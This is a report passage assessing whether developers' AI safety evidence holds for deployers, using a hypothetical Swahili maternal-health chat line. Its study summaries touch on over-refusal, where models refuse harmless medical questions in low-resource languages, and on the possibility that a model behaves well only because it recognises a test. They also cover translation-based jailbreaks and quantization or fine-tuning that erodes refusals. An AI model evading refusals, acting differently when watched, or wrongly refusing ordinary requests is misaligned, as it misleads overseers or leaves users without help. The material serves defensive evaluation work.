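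An inability argument depends on what help the testers gave the model and how hard they tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers built better software around the same model, and it then exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A test can therefore prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, because it might have succeeded with more help.

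Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. They allow that testers could assess the risk of misuse if they were better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, for instance because only the testers could train the model further. Testers don't have this advantage with an open-weight model, because attackers can train it further too.

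An inability argument that is sound in the developer's setting should therefore hold wherever the model gets no more help than it had in the tests. It would probably hold for the hypothetical chat line if the line used the developer's API, since it would add no tools or further training. RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, would find it harder to rely on the argument, because its coding agent would have tools, memory and permission to change software. If the model's Swahili were poor, the chat line would be less useful for building weapons but more likely to give a pregnant woman bad advice.

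A safeguard argument depends on the language of the conversation, which filters are running and who is watching. Each of these can change when a customer takes over the model, as RobotCorp found with DeepMind's oversight. The argument also depends on how quickly people can respond. One unresolved doubt that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recorded in that trial was that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. A midwife at the hypothetical health service who read the night's conversations at eight in the morning might improve the chat line, but she would be too late to help a woman who wrote at midnight.

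Safeguards can also fail together. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) warn in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 6% of Swahili conversations and a filter misses 10% of dangerous answers. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, dangerous advice reaches users in 0.6% of conversations. But if the filter misinterprets the same messages as the model, it may miss nearly all of the dangerous answers, and the rate stays close to 6%. A developer that tested the filter only in English could not tell which rate to expect.

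An alignment argument would carry over furthest if it were true, because the good behaviour would come with the model and would not depend on the customer's staff or software. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues know of no alignment case that a customer could use, and the case study by Feakins and colleagues has to build on theoretical sketches. Evidence is also hard to get. Researchers can put a model in a situation where it could apparently do harm unseen, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a test can reveal misalignment but cannot rule it out. A model that behaves well may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Even a model that reliably behaves as its developer intends can misread a message in Swahili, so a convincing alignment argument would not rule out mistakes.

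The table ranks the arguments by how well they would carry over to a new setting, assuming they are sound in the developer's own. A measured failure rate ranks last because it depends on the users as well as the system.

| Evidence or argument | Carries over if | For the hypothetical chat line |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment argument | The model behaves as intended in situations that nobody tested | Would carry over, but no usable case is known, and mistakes would remain |
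| Inability argument | The new setting gives the model no more help than the testers did | Probably carries over for weapons; has no bearing on bad medical advice |
| Safeguard argument | The same safeguards are running and work for the new users | Unknown until someone checks the filters, the language and the oversight |
| Measured failure rate | The kinds of use have known shares and unchanged failure rates | Needs a Swahili figure from messages like those of its users |

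The ranking measures portability, not strength. A well-tested filter may be better protection than a weak inability argument if the deployer also gets the filter.

### Safety in general and safety in use

McDermid and colleagues call the work of frontier developers "upstream" safety, which mostly assesses what a model can do regardless of where it will be used. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a system in its place of use. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Neither set of precautions would be adequate for the same robot in the other setting.

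Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will be used. The car industry has a standard procedure for this, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in various combinations. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

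They would like developers to pass on what they learn about how models fail, so that downstream engineers can ask specific questions. When a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, for example, engineers need to know whether the road signs have the same meanings and sizes, since size affects how far away the car can read them. Similarly, in response to a developer's warning about languages, the hypothetical health service could list the phrases that local women use for blurred vision, swelling and bleeding, and ask whether the model understands them.

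A developer might object that none of this applies to catastrophic risks. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, its failure rate is zero for every kind of user, so the sum is zero whatever the shares. A district health service has no expertise in weapons, and an attacker has easier ways to reach a model than through a maternal-health line.

This objection is largely right for the chat line. Tests admittedly cannot establish a rate of exactly zero, and Kaur calculates that for sufficiently rare harms, even a clean result from 100,000 prompts provides almost no evidence of safety. But this is a weakness in the developer's own evidence, and the health service could not fix it by testing a few hundred prompts in Swahili.

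The objection fails when the claim depends on something the deployer can change. Further training or new tools could give the model abilities that the developer never tested. The claim may also depend on safeguards, as it would for Fable 5.1, which could help with known weapons if its safeguards were removed. The deployer then needs to know that the safeguards work in its own product and languages.

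McDermid and colleagues compare these dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the plane's power, fuel and hydraulic lines, because the damage spreads far beyond the part that failed. They suggest that national AI regulators concentrate on such dangers, while each industry's regulators deal with particular uses. Under that division, the hypothetical health service would not have to test its model for knowledge of weapons, but it would have to confirm with the software firm that nobody had trained the model further, connected it to new tools or switched off the developer's filters.

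## Checking whether refusals and filters work in the users' language

Suppose the software firm confirms that the developer's filters are running and that nobody has trained the hypothetical chat line's model further. The health service would still not know whether the filters and the model's refusals work in Swahili. Developers mostly use English examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and outside researchers have measured how well this training works in other languages. Their results range from a gap of a few percentage points to an almost complete loss of refusals, and a few models are less safe in English than in other languages.

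*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The share stayed below 15% in high-resource languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

Later tests mostly show a smaller gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial of 100 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The researchers dropped the 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so a good score in Yoruba would have reflected poor language ability rather than good safeguards. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe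 answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, a rate of 9.3% across those five languages. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, but zero failures in 75 attempts is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%, so the real gap may be smaller than nine points.

### How large the gap is

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by national AI institutes of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes began with 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking), and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating the prompts into nine other languages added more than 6,000, though not every prompt was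 translated into every language. Reviewers at the institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. In the Japanese institute's own test, jailbreak attempts on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model.

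English was not the safest language in every category. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. An average can hide such differences. In French, the models' overall results were within about one percentage point of their English results, but they did 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking and 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information.

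The choice of model mattered for Swahili, where the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. The Kenyan reviewers saw answers that switched into English, repeated the prompt, answered a different question, or gave part of the harmful instructions before refusing. Some answers promised not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

The hypothetical health service could use this to learn what to look for in trial answers, but not to choose a model. The institutes did the work by February 2025, on models that are now old, and took most results from a single run. They also identified the models only as Model A and Model B, so a deployer cannot tell which did better in Swahili.

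Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They gave each configuration 315 requests, ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million answers. In 22 of the configurations, the model was less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

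A configuration is one model at one setting for how random its answers are, so the 61 configurations represent only 16 models. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers much more often in English (22.0% of requests) than in Bengali (12.3%). DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of requests overall, so its reversal of the expected pattern rests on few failures. As earlier research would predict, the GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, though their overall failure rates were only 4.2% to 6.6%.

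Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it had not understood the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of answers, so this explained little. They also repeated the study with different prompts, and again 22 configurations, this time out of 53, were least safe in English. But eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. The reversal therefore seems real, but which models show it depends on the test.

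### Weak models, hard requests and hard languages

A failure rate does not show why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues try to separate the causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In their version, the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is:

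P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety
- δ, how much safer or less safe this model is in this language
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes things for all models
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language
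- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

Every model receives every request in every language, and the pattern of failures shows the cause. If most models fail on a request even in English, the request is hard. If most models do worse on most requests in Javanese, the language is hard. If only one model does worse in Javanese, the weakness is specific to that model. If models that otherwise cope with Javanese fail on a single request, the problem is specific to that request in Javanese. The researchers use 40 requests that behave almost identically in all ten languages to keep the scale the same across them.

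In an invented example, a model has θ = 3, a request has β = 0.5, and α = 1. In English, the remaining terms are zero, so the bracket is 2.5 and the probability of a safe answer is about 92%. In Swahili, δ = −0.3, γ = 0.4 and τ = 0.2, which lowers the bracket to 1.6 and the probability to 83%. A second request is equally hard in English but has τ = 1.8 in Swahili. Its bracket there is zero, so the model answers safely only half the time. An average score for Swahili would hide this request among many easier ones.

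After allowing for the general effect of each language, Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of requests were harder in Swahili than in English and 44% were harder in Javanese, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The hardest requests tended to be about theft and weapons rather than abstract subjects such as discrimination. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation.

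Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between runs. A single safe refusal in Swahili is therefore weaker evidence than one in English, and the institutes' single-run results are probably least certain for the languages where deployers most need them.

### The 79-language study

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) compared ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measured the bypass rate, which is how often a request that got a safe answer in English got an unsafe one when translated. Average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, far more than the gap in the institutes' test.

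A measure of this kind leaves out requests that the model answered unsafely in English but safely in translation, so it could not detect the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found. Random variation can also inflate the measure unless the researcher corrects for it. A model that gave unsafe answers to a random 20% of requests in every language would have a bypass rate of 20%, even though it was equally safe in all of them.

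Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families and that the order of the families was similar across models. But the translations tended to fail in the same families, which makes it hard to tell a weak safeguard from a garbled request. The differences between models in this pattern held up in every check, but nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the same quantity in three ways from the same answers. The hypothetical health service should not choose one model over another because it came slightly higher in such a ranking.

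Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). The company published an earlier study with nearly the same title as Migone's and the same numbers of models and languages. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025) used commercial machine translation and an automatic grader, and reports that unsafe answers rose by 6 to 25 percentage points for most models outside English. It ends with an offer to evaluate readers' models. Welo Data therefore gains when customers worry about other languages, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. However, Migone's caveats about translation and unstable rankings do not help the company's sales message.

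Two of Welo Data's findings are directly relevant to the hypothetical chat line. Models handled requests about suicide and self-harm particularly well in English, but this protection weakened considerably in low-resource languages. Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili, were among those with 60% to 90% higher odds of an unsafe answer than low-resource Indo-European languages.

### Why the studies disagree

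Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a failure. Several groups have tested Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, for example. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful requests, while *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found that it gave unsafe answers to at most eight of 75. A model can fail to refuse without providing anything harmful, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense, and an automatic grader can easily count that as compliance.

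Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 228 of the requests to reflect Nigerian politics, ethnic relations and everyday abuse, and adapted the rest from existing English tests. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the request. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 answers, or 120 for each model in each language, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

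| Model | Refused, English → Yoruba | Harmful answers, English → Yoruba | Understood, English → Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |

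Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of requests in Yoruba, which may be why it gave harmful answers to just 1% and looks like the safest choice for Yoruba speakers by that measure. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of requests and gave harmful answers to 28%, about twice its English rate. A later version with better Yoruba might therefore be both more useful and more dangerous, and a deployer that relied on the 1% figure would get no warning.

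A model can understand Yoruba and still refuse harmful requests, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba requests but refused almost none of them, and it gave more than twice as many harmful answers as in English. A small firm might well have chosen either of these compact commercial models for a chat line, and their harm rates in English are only five percentage points apart.

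The comprehension scores may be unreliable. Reviewers scored GPT-4o mini as understanding only half of the English requests, fewer than in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. They may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand.

Refusal rates alone can mislead in the same way. Faruna (2026) reports in *LSR* that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The order roughly follows each language's likely share of the training data. But with only 14 prompts per language, one answer moves the rate by seven percentage points, and the figures do not show how many of the remaining answers were harmful.

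*TukaBench* (2026), another test for African languages, shows no consistent rise in harmful answers when requests are not in English. Some models gave more harmful answers, others gave as many or fewer, and many often failed to engage with the request. The newer GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer off-target ones than GPT-4o in every language tested.

Some researchers also translate English prompts, while others write new ones. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, finds that they often rely on translation and that few test for locally grounded harms. In *TukaBench*, prompts rooted in local culture exposed more failures than direct translations did. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, reports nearly the reverse for leading open-weight models. Localised prompts drew fewer harmful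 answers from five of seven models on one set of requests and from six of seven on another, though they drew more from Apertus-8B and a version of Olmo.

The reason these two results differ is unclear. Local wording might look less like the examples a model was trained to refuse, or it might make the harm plainer. Either way, a deployer cannot assume that a translated test errs toward overestimating the risk.

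### Why a model may understand a request and still not refuse

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They averaged a model's activations for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. They treat the difference, a long list of numbers, as the model's English refusal signal. They then made the same calculation in each African language, using translations that native speakers had corrected, and worked out how much of the English signal was left:

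retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is a list of numbers giving the difference between harmful and safe prompts in one language, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The share is 100% if the signal is identical in both languages, zero if the two signals are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposite directions.

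The retained share was below 10% for most combinations of model and language, and often negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%. In Mistral and Qwen 2.5, the Swahili share was slightly below zero. A Swahili-speaking deployer could therefore get quite different protection from three open-weight models of similar size.

Oppong and colleagues argue that the models represent the meaning of these prompts but don't connect it to refusal. In one example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The researchers also wrote a culturally adapted version of each prompt, and the models represented these almost exactly like the literal translations. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers subtracted the same safe prompts from both versions, which by itself makes the results more alike. They describe their evidence as correlational,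 and it covers only models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer stronger evidence for a similar explanation, because they intervened in the models as well as observing them. They tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili. A harmfulness signal taken from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, but it was weaker there, often too weak to trigger a refusal. When the researchers strengthened it, the models refused many more harmful requests, though not all.

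The two studies differ on how much of the signal is left. Oppong and colleagues found almost none for Swahili in Qwen 2.5, while Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal there and in every other language they tested. Aziz and colleagues built their signal from ten languages instead of English alone and used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

If Aziz and colleagues are right, developers could fix part of the problem without retraining the model, using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Their method widened the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods. The hypothetical health service could not use the method through a developer's API, because the method requires access to the model's activations, but the service could ask the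 developer why nobody had applied it to Swahili.

The language of the documents a model consults matters, as well as the language of the user's message. A chat line might, for example, give the model Swahili leaflets or web pages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a test that kept the harmful request in English and changed only the language of the web page the model consulted. Refusals by closed commercial models fell from 49.1% with English pages to 43.2% with pages in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. Mid-sized models with 27 to 31 billion parameters showed no such fall, but the researchers ran the two halves of that comparison under different limits.

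### Filters

A filter is usually trained separately from the main model, so it can fail in a language that the model handles well. It can also catch what the model misses, so a deployer needs separate test results for the filter and the model.

Filter makers now claim to cover many languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but notes that the multilingual data behind such filters is largely machine-translated from English. Such data includes Swahili words, but perhaps not the way a woman in a village would hint that she wants to harm herself.

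*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a competing filter, similarly warns that a filter can score well in English but do much worse in other languages, because nobody has tested how it separates harmful from harmless text in them. The paper tests its own filter on an outside collection of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages. It reports missed harm separately from harmless text that the filter blocked, which is better practice than giving a single score. However, that collection also consists of translated English, so it cannot show how the filter handles messages that people wrote in their own language.

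Anyanwu and colleagues cite a much steeper fall on UbuntuGuard, a test of whether models apply written safety policies in ten low-resource African languages. One model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number out of 100, dropped from an already poor 36.94 in English to 1.41. General-purpose models did better on this test than models built for safety, so a specialised filter may not be the stronger part of a deployer's system.

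Other filters monitor agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) reported how often such filters changed their verdict when researchers reworded the same material in English. The rate was at most 1.4 percentage points after subtracting the filters' ordinary run-to-run noise. A developer could fairly cite this as evidence that its filter doesn't depend on exact English phrasing, but not that the filter works in Swahili, because a filter may handle every English paraphrase and still misclassify a translation.

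### Finding a result for the right model and language

Outside research covers some languages much better than others. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language among the ten in Zhang and colleagues' main test, and also among the ten in the institutes' test. Neither has any results for Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic or Twi. For Twi, the detailed evidence from Oppong and colleagues concerns small open-weight models, and for Igala, Faruna's figures are based on 14 prompts to one model. A ministry planning a service in one of these languages would have little evidence about the commercial model it was likely to buy.

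Research also lags behind model releases. The newest Claude model that Zhang and colleagues name is Haiku 4.5, and Anyanwu and colleagues tested no Claude model at all. If the health service chose Fable 5.1, it would have no Swahili refusal rate from either study. It could not safely assume that an older Claude model's rate still applied, since Zhang and colleagues found large differences even within the Grok family.

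The developer is best placed to fill this gap, and its system card is the obvious place to look. A useful entry would state the model version, the language, the number of prompts and who wrote them. It would also give three rates for that language: how often the model provided something harmful, refused a harmless request, or gave an answer that didn't address the prompt. Without Swahili results, the service has no evidence that the developer's safeguard argument holds for its users, however strong the English results are.

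Most of these tests also measure whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. Few women who write to a maternal-health line will want to do harm, and for them a mistaken refusal may be the greater danger. They will ask about bleeding, miscarriage, sex and HIV, and a model or filter that handles Swahili poorly could mistake such a question for a forbidden one. Aziz and colleagues found that the three models they tested refused 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages. Those requests were not medical, so the rate may not apply to the chat line. If it did, about one in ten women with an ordinary question would be refused help.

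## Checking how the model is hosted and built into a product

Even a good refusal rate in Swahili applies only to the system that was tested. The hypothetical health service would use a product that a software firm assembled from a model, a host, a system prompt and perhaps some leaflets. Any of these may differ from what the developer or an outside researcher tested, and the product could still carry the tested model's name.

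*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that customers should identify a hosted model by more than its name. Its definition of a hosted model includes the exact variant, the provider, how other software connects to it, how much text it accepts, its price, speed and reliability, and the time of measurement. A deployer concerned with safety also has to consider what the software firm adds to the model.

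| Layer | What can change | Safety claim affected |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Someone trains the model further or substitutes a smaller one from the same family | Potentially every claim |
| Compression | Someone rounds the parameters to fewer bits | Refusals and the accuracy of advice |
| Host | Another company runs the model with its own settings and length limits | Safeguard argument and measured failure rates |
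| System prompt | The firm writes its own standing instructions | Refusals and the handling of sensitive topics |
| Filters | The host or the firm omits, replaces or loosens them | Safeguard argument |
| Retrieved documents | Software adds passages from leaflets or web pages to the prompt | Refusals and the accuracy of advice |
| Tools | The model can look up records, send messages or run code | Inability argument |
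| Number of agents | Several copies of the model divide the work | Any claim that rests on tests of one copy |
| Version | The provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name | Every measured result |

### Why a small budget favours riskier versions

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, plus working memory. At 4 bits it takes up 3.5 GB, which an ordinary graphics card can hold. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) gives this as one reason clinics compress models. Another is that most healthcare settings cannot process protected patient data in the cloud, so they need a model that fits on their own machine.

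Poor connectivity has a similar effect. A clinic that loses its connection every afternoon cannot depend on a developer's API, but a small model on a local computer would keep working. A local model would not help the hypothetical chat line much in this respect, because the women's messages arrive over the internet anyway. Its reasons for hosting its own model would be cost and privacy.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals trained into it, but not the filters, monitoring and account checks that the developer runs on its own servers. Some companies publish filters separately, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but the software firm would have to install one, pay for the extra computing power and find out whether it works in Swahili.

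Open-weight models also tend to do worse on safety tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. Missing filters may explain little of this gap, since the two groups also differ in size and age. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%.

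### Compression

Compression, which engineers call quantization, rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values. Suppose the parameters in one part of a model lie between −0.375 and 0.375. An 8-bit format has 256 values about 0.003 apart, so rounding moves a parameter by at most 0.0015. A 4-bit format has 16 values 0.05 apart, so rounding can move it by up to 0.025. Each error is tiny, but across billions of parameters the errors can together change a borderline answer from refusal to compliance.

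Researchers mostly find that 8-bit compression changes little. Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and at 8 bits none lost more than 1.9% of its score on multiple-choice medical tests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests than before compression, and Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused 28.3% fewer. Meditron's drop was only from about 46 of the 450 requests to 33. Before compression, the five models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of the requests, so the choice of model affected refusals far more than the number of bits did.

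One of their results is directly relevant to the hypothetical chat line. When Qwen2.5-7B was compressed to 4 bits, its overall score on health conversations fell by 3%, but its score on those that called for an emergency referral fell by 26.8%. However, only 19 conversations called for a referral, and each model graded its own answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 23% overall but by only 2.6% on emergencies. The health service should therefore test answers about danger signs separately, but it has no good evidence that compression harms those answers most.

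A software firm that compresses a model will probably check that the model's answers still read well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression format to see whether such a check would reveal a loss of safety. In nine, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in Llama 3.2 1B, compressed with a 4-bit format called GPTQ, even though its quality score rose by 8.5 points.

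Formats with the same number of bits can also differ widely in their effect on refusals. In Kadadekar's tests, a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, as judged by another model, while GPTQ and AWQ, also 4-bit formats, changed it by more than 50 points in the worst cases. But AWQ is not always worse than other 4-bit formats. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% in a plainer 4-bit format. With 300 requests, the two formats differed from full precision by only 11 and 13 answers, which could be chance. The plainer format had a clearer effect on requests to deceive someone, raising compliance from 42.7% to 53.7%.

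Compression can make very small models produce nonsense. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%, but 42% of its answers became highly repetitive. Some of the measured rise may therefore come from nonsensical answers being counted as compliance.

Compression may reduce a model's safety more in other languages than in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) measured how often compressed models gave safe answers to harmful requests in three languages.

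| Model and format | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit (LLM.int8) | 83.1% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit (AWQ) | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 8-bit (LLM.int8) | 88.1% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4-bit (AWQ) | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
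| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

After compression with GPTQ, Qwen lost almost nothing in English but seven points in Korean and nine in Arabic. An English-only test of the compressed model would have missed this. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to decide which rounding errors matter most, and that text is usually in English, which may partly explain the gap. The researchers counted nonsensical answers separately from safe ones, so some of the drop may reflect lost fluency.

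None of these four studies tested compression in a low-resource language. Korean and Arabic are not low-resource, but the larger losses in them suggest that compression might also cause larger losses in Swahili than in English. The size of any effect is unknown.

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to repair the compressed models by keeping the 60% of parameters that matter most for safety and fairness at full precision. With AWQ, Llama's rate of safe answers in Korean then rose from 9.6% to 66.1%, far above the original model's rate. But a model with 60% of its parameters at 16 bits and the rest at 4 averages 11.2 bits per parameter, which saves 30% of the memory instead of the 75% saved by storing them all at 4 bits. A clinic that compressed a model to fit an old machine might be unable to run the repaired version.

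### Further training on harmless data

A software firm might fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on a thousand of the midwives' past replies to improve its Swahili and tone. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour well beyond the training examples, and it can weaken refusals even if every example is harmless.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. They repeated this in nine languages and with various settings, comparing 357 models. Before this training, Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of 440 harmful requests in English. It complied with 65.5% after training on the English data and 76.8% after training on the same data in Hindi. A larger model, Gemma 3 4B, changed little on English tests after training in English, but after training in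 Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

Not every model became less safe. After training in Hindi, the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, complied with fewer harmful requests in English, falling from 83.2% to 36.5%. It also became less likely to follow harmless instructions, so the training had probably damaged it. The languages included Tagalog and Irish but no African language.

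Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report less worrying results, for English only, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, Qwen3 4B became safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B became less safe on average. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. Hawkins and colleagues also saw the largest effects after a single pass, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. A firm with little money for computing might well stop after one pass, before safety recovers.

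The automatic grader can also raise false alarms. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, one model trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the grader marked many of these answers as unsafe. If the hypothetical chat line's software firm fine-tunes a model, it should run the same Swahili refusal test before and after, and have someone read a sample of the answers.

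### The developer's interface and other hosts

Developers don't always give API customers the safeguards that users of their own chat products get. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the US broadcaster NPR, reported a dispute over this. A consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots voters' questions before the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit said it got comparable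 results on the web version.

Both statements could be true, since the missing safeguards may have had little to do with out-of-date registration deadlines. Neither should reassure deployers much. If Anthropic's explanation is right, organisations that build on the API get less protection than people who use the company's website. The safeguards do not fix the problem if the web version is equally inaccurate.

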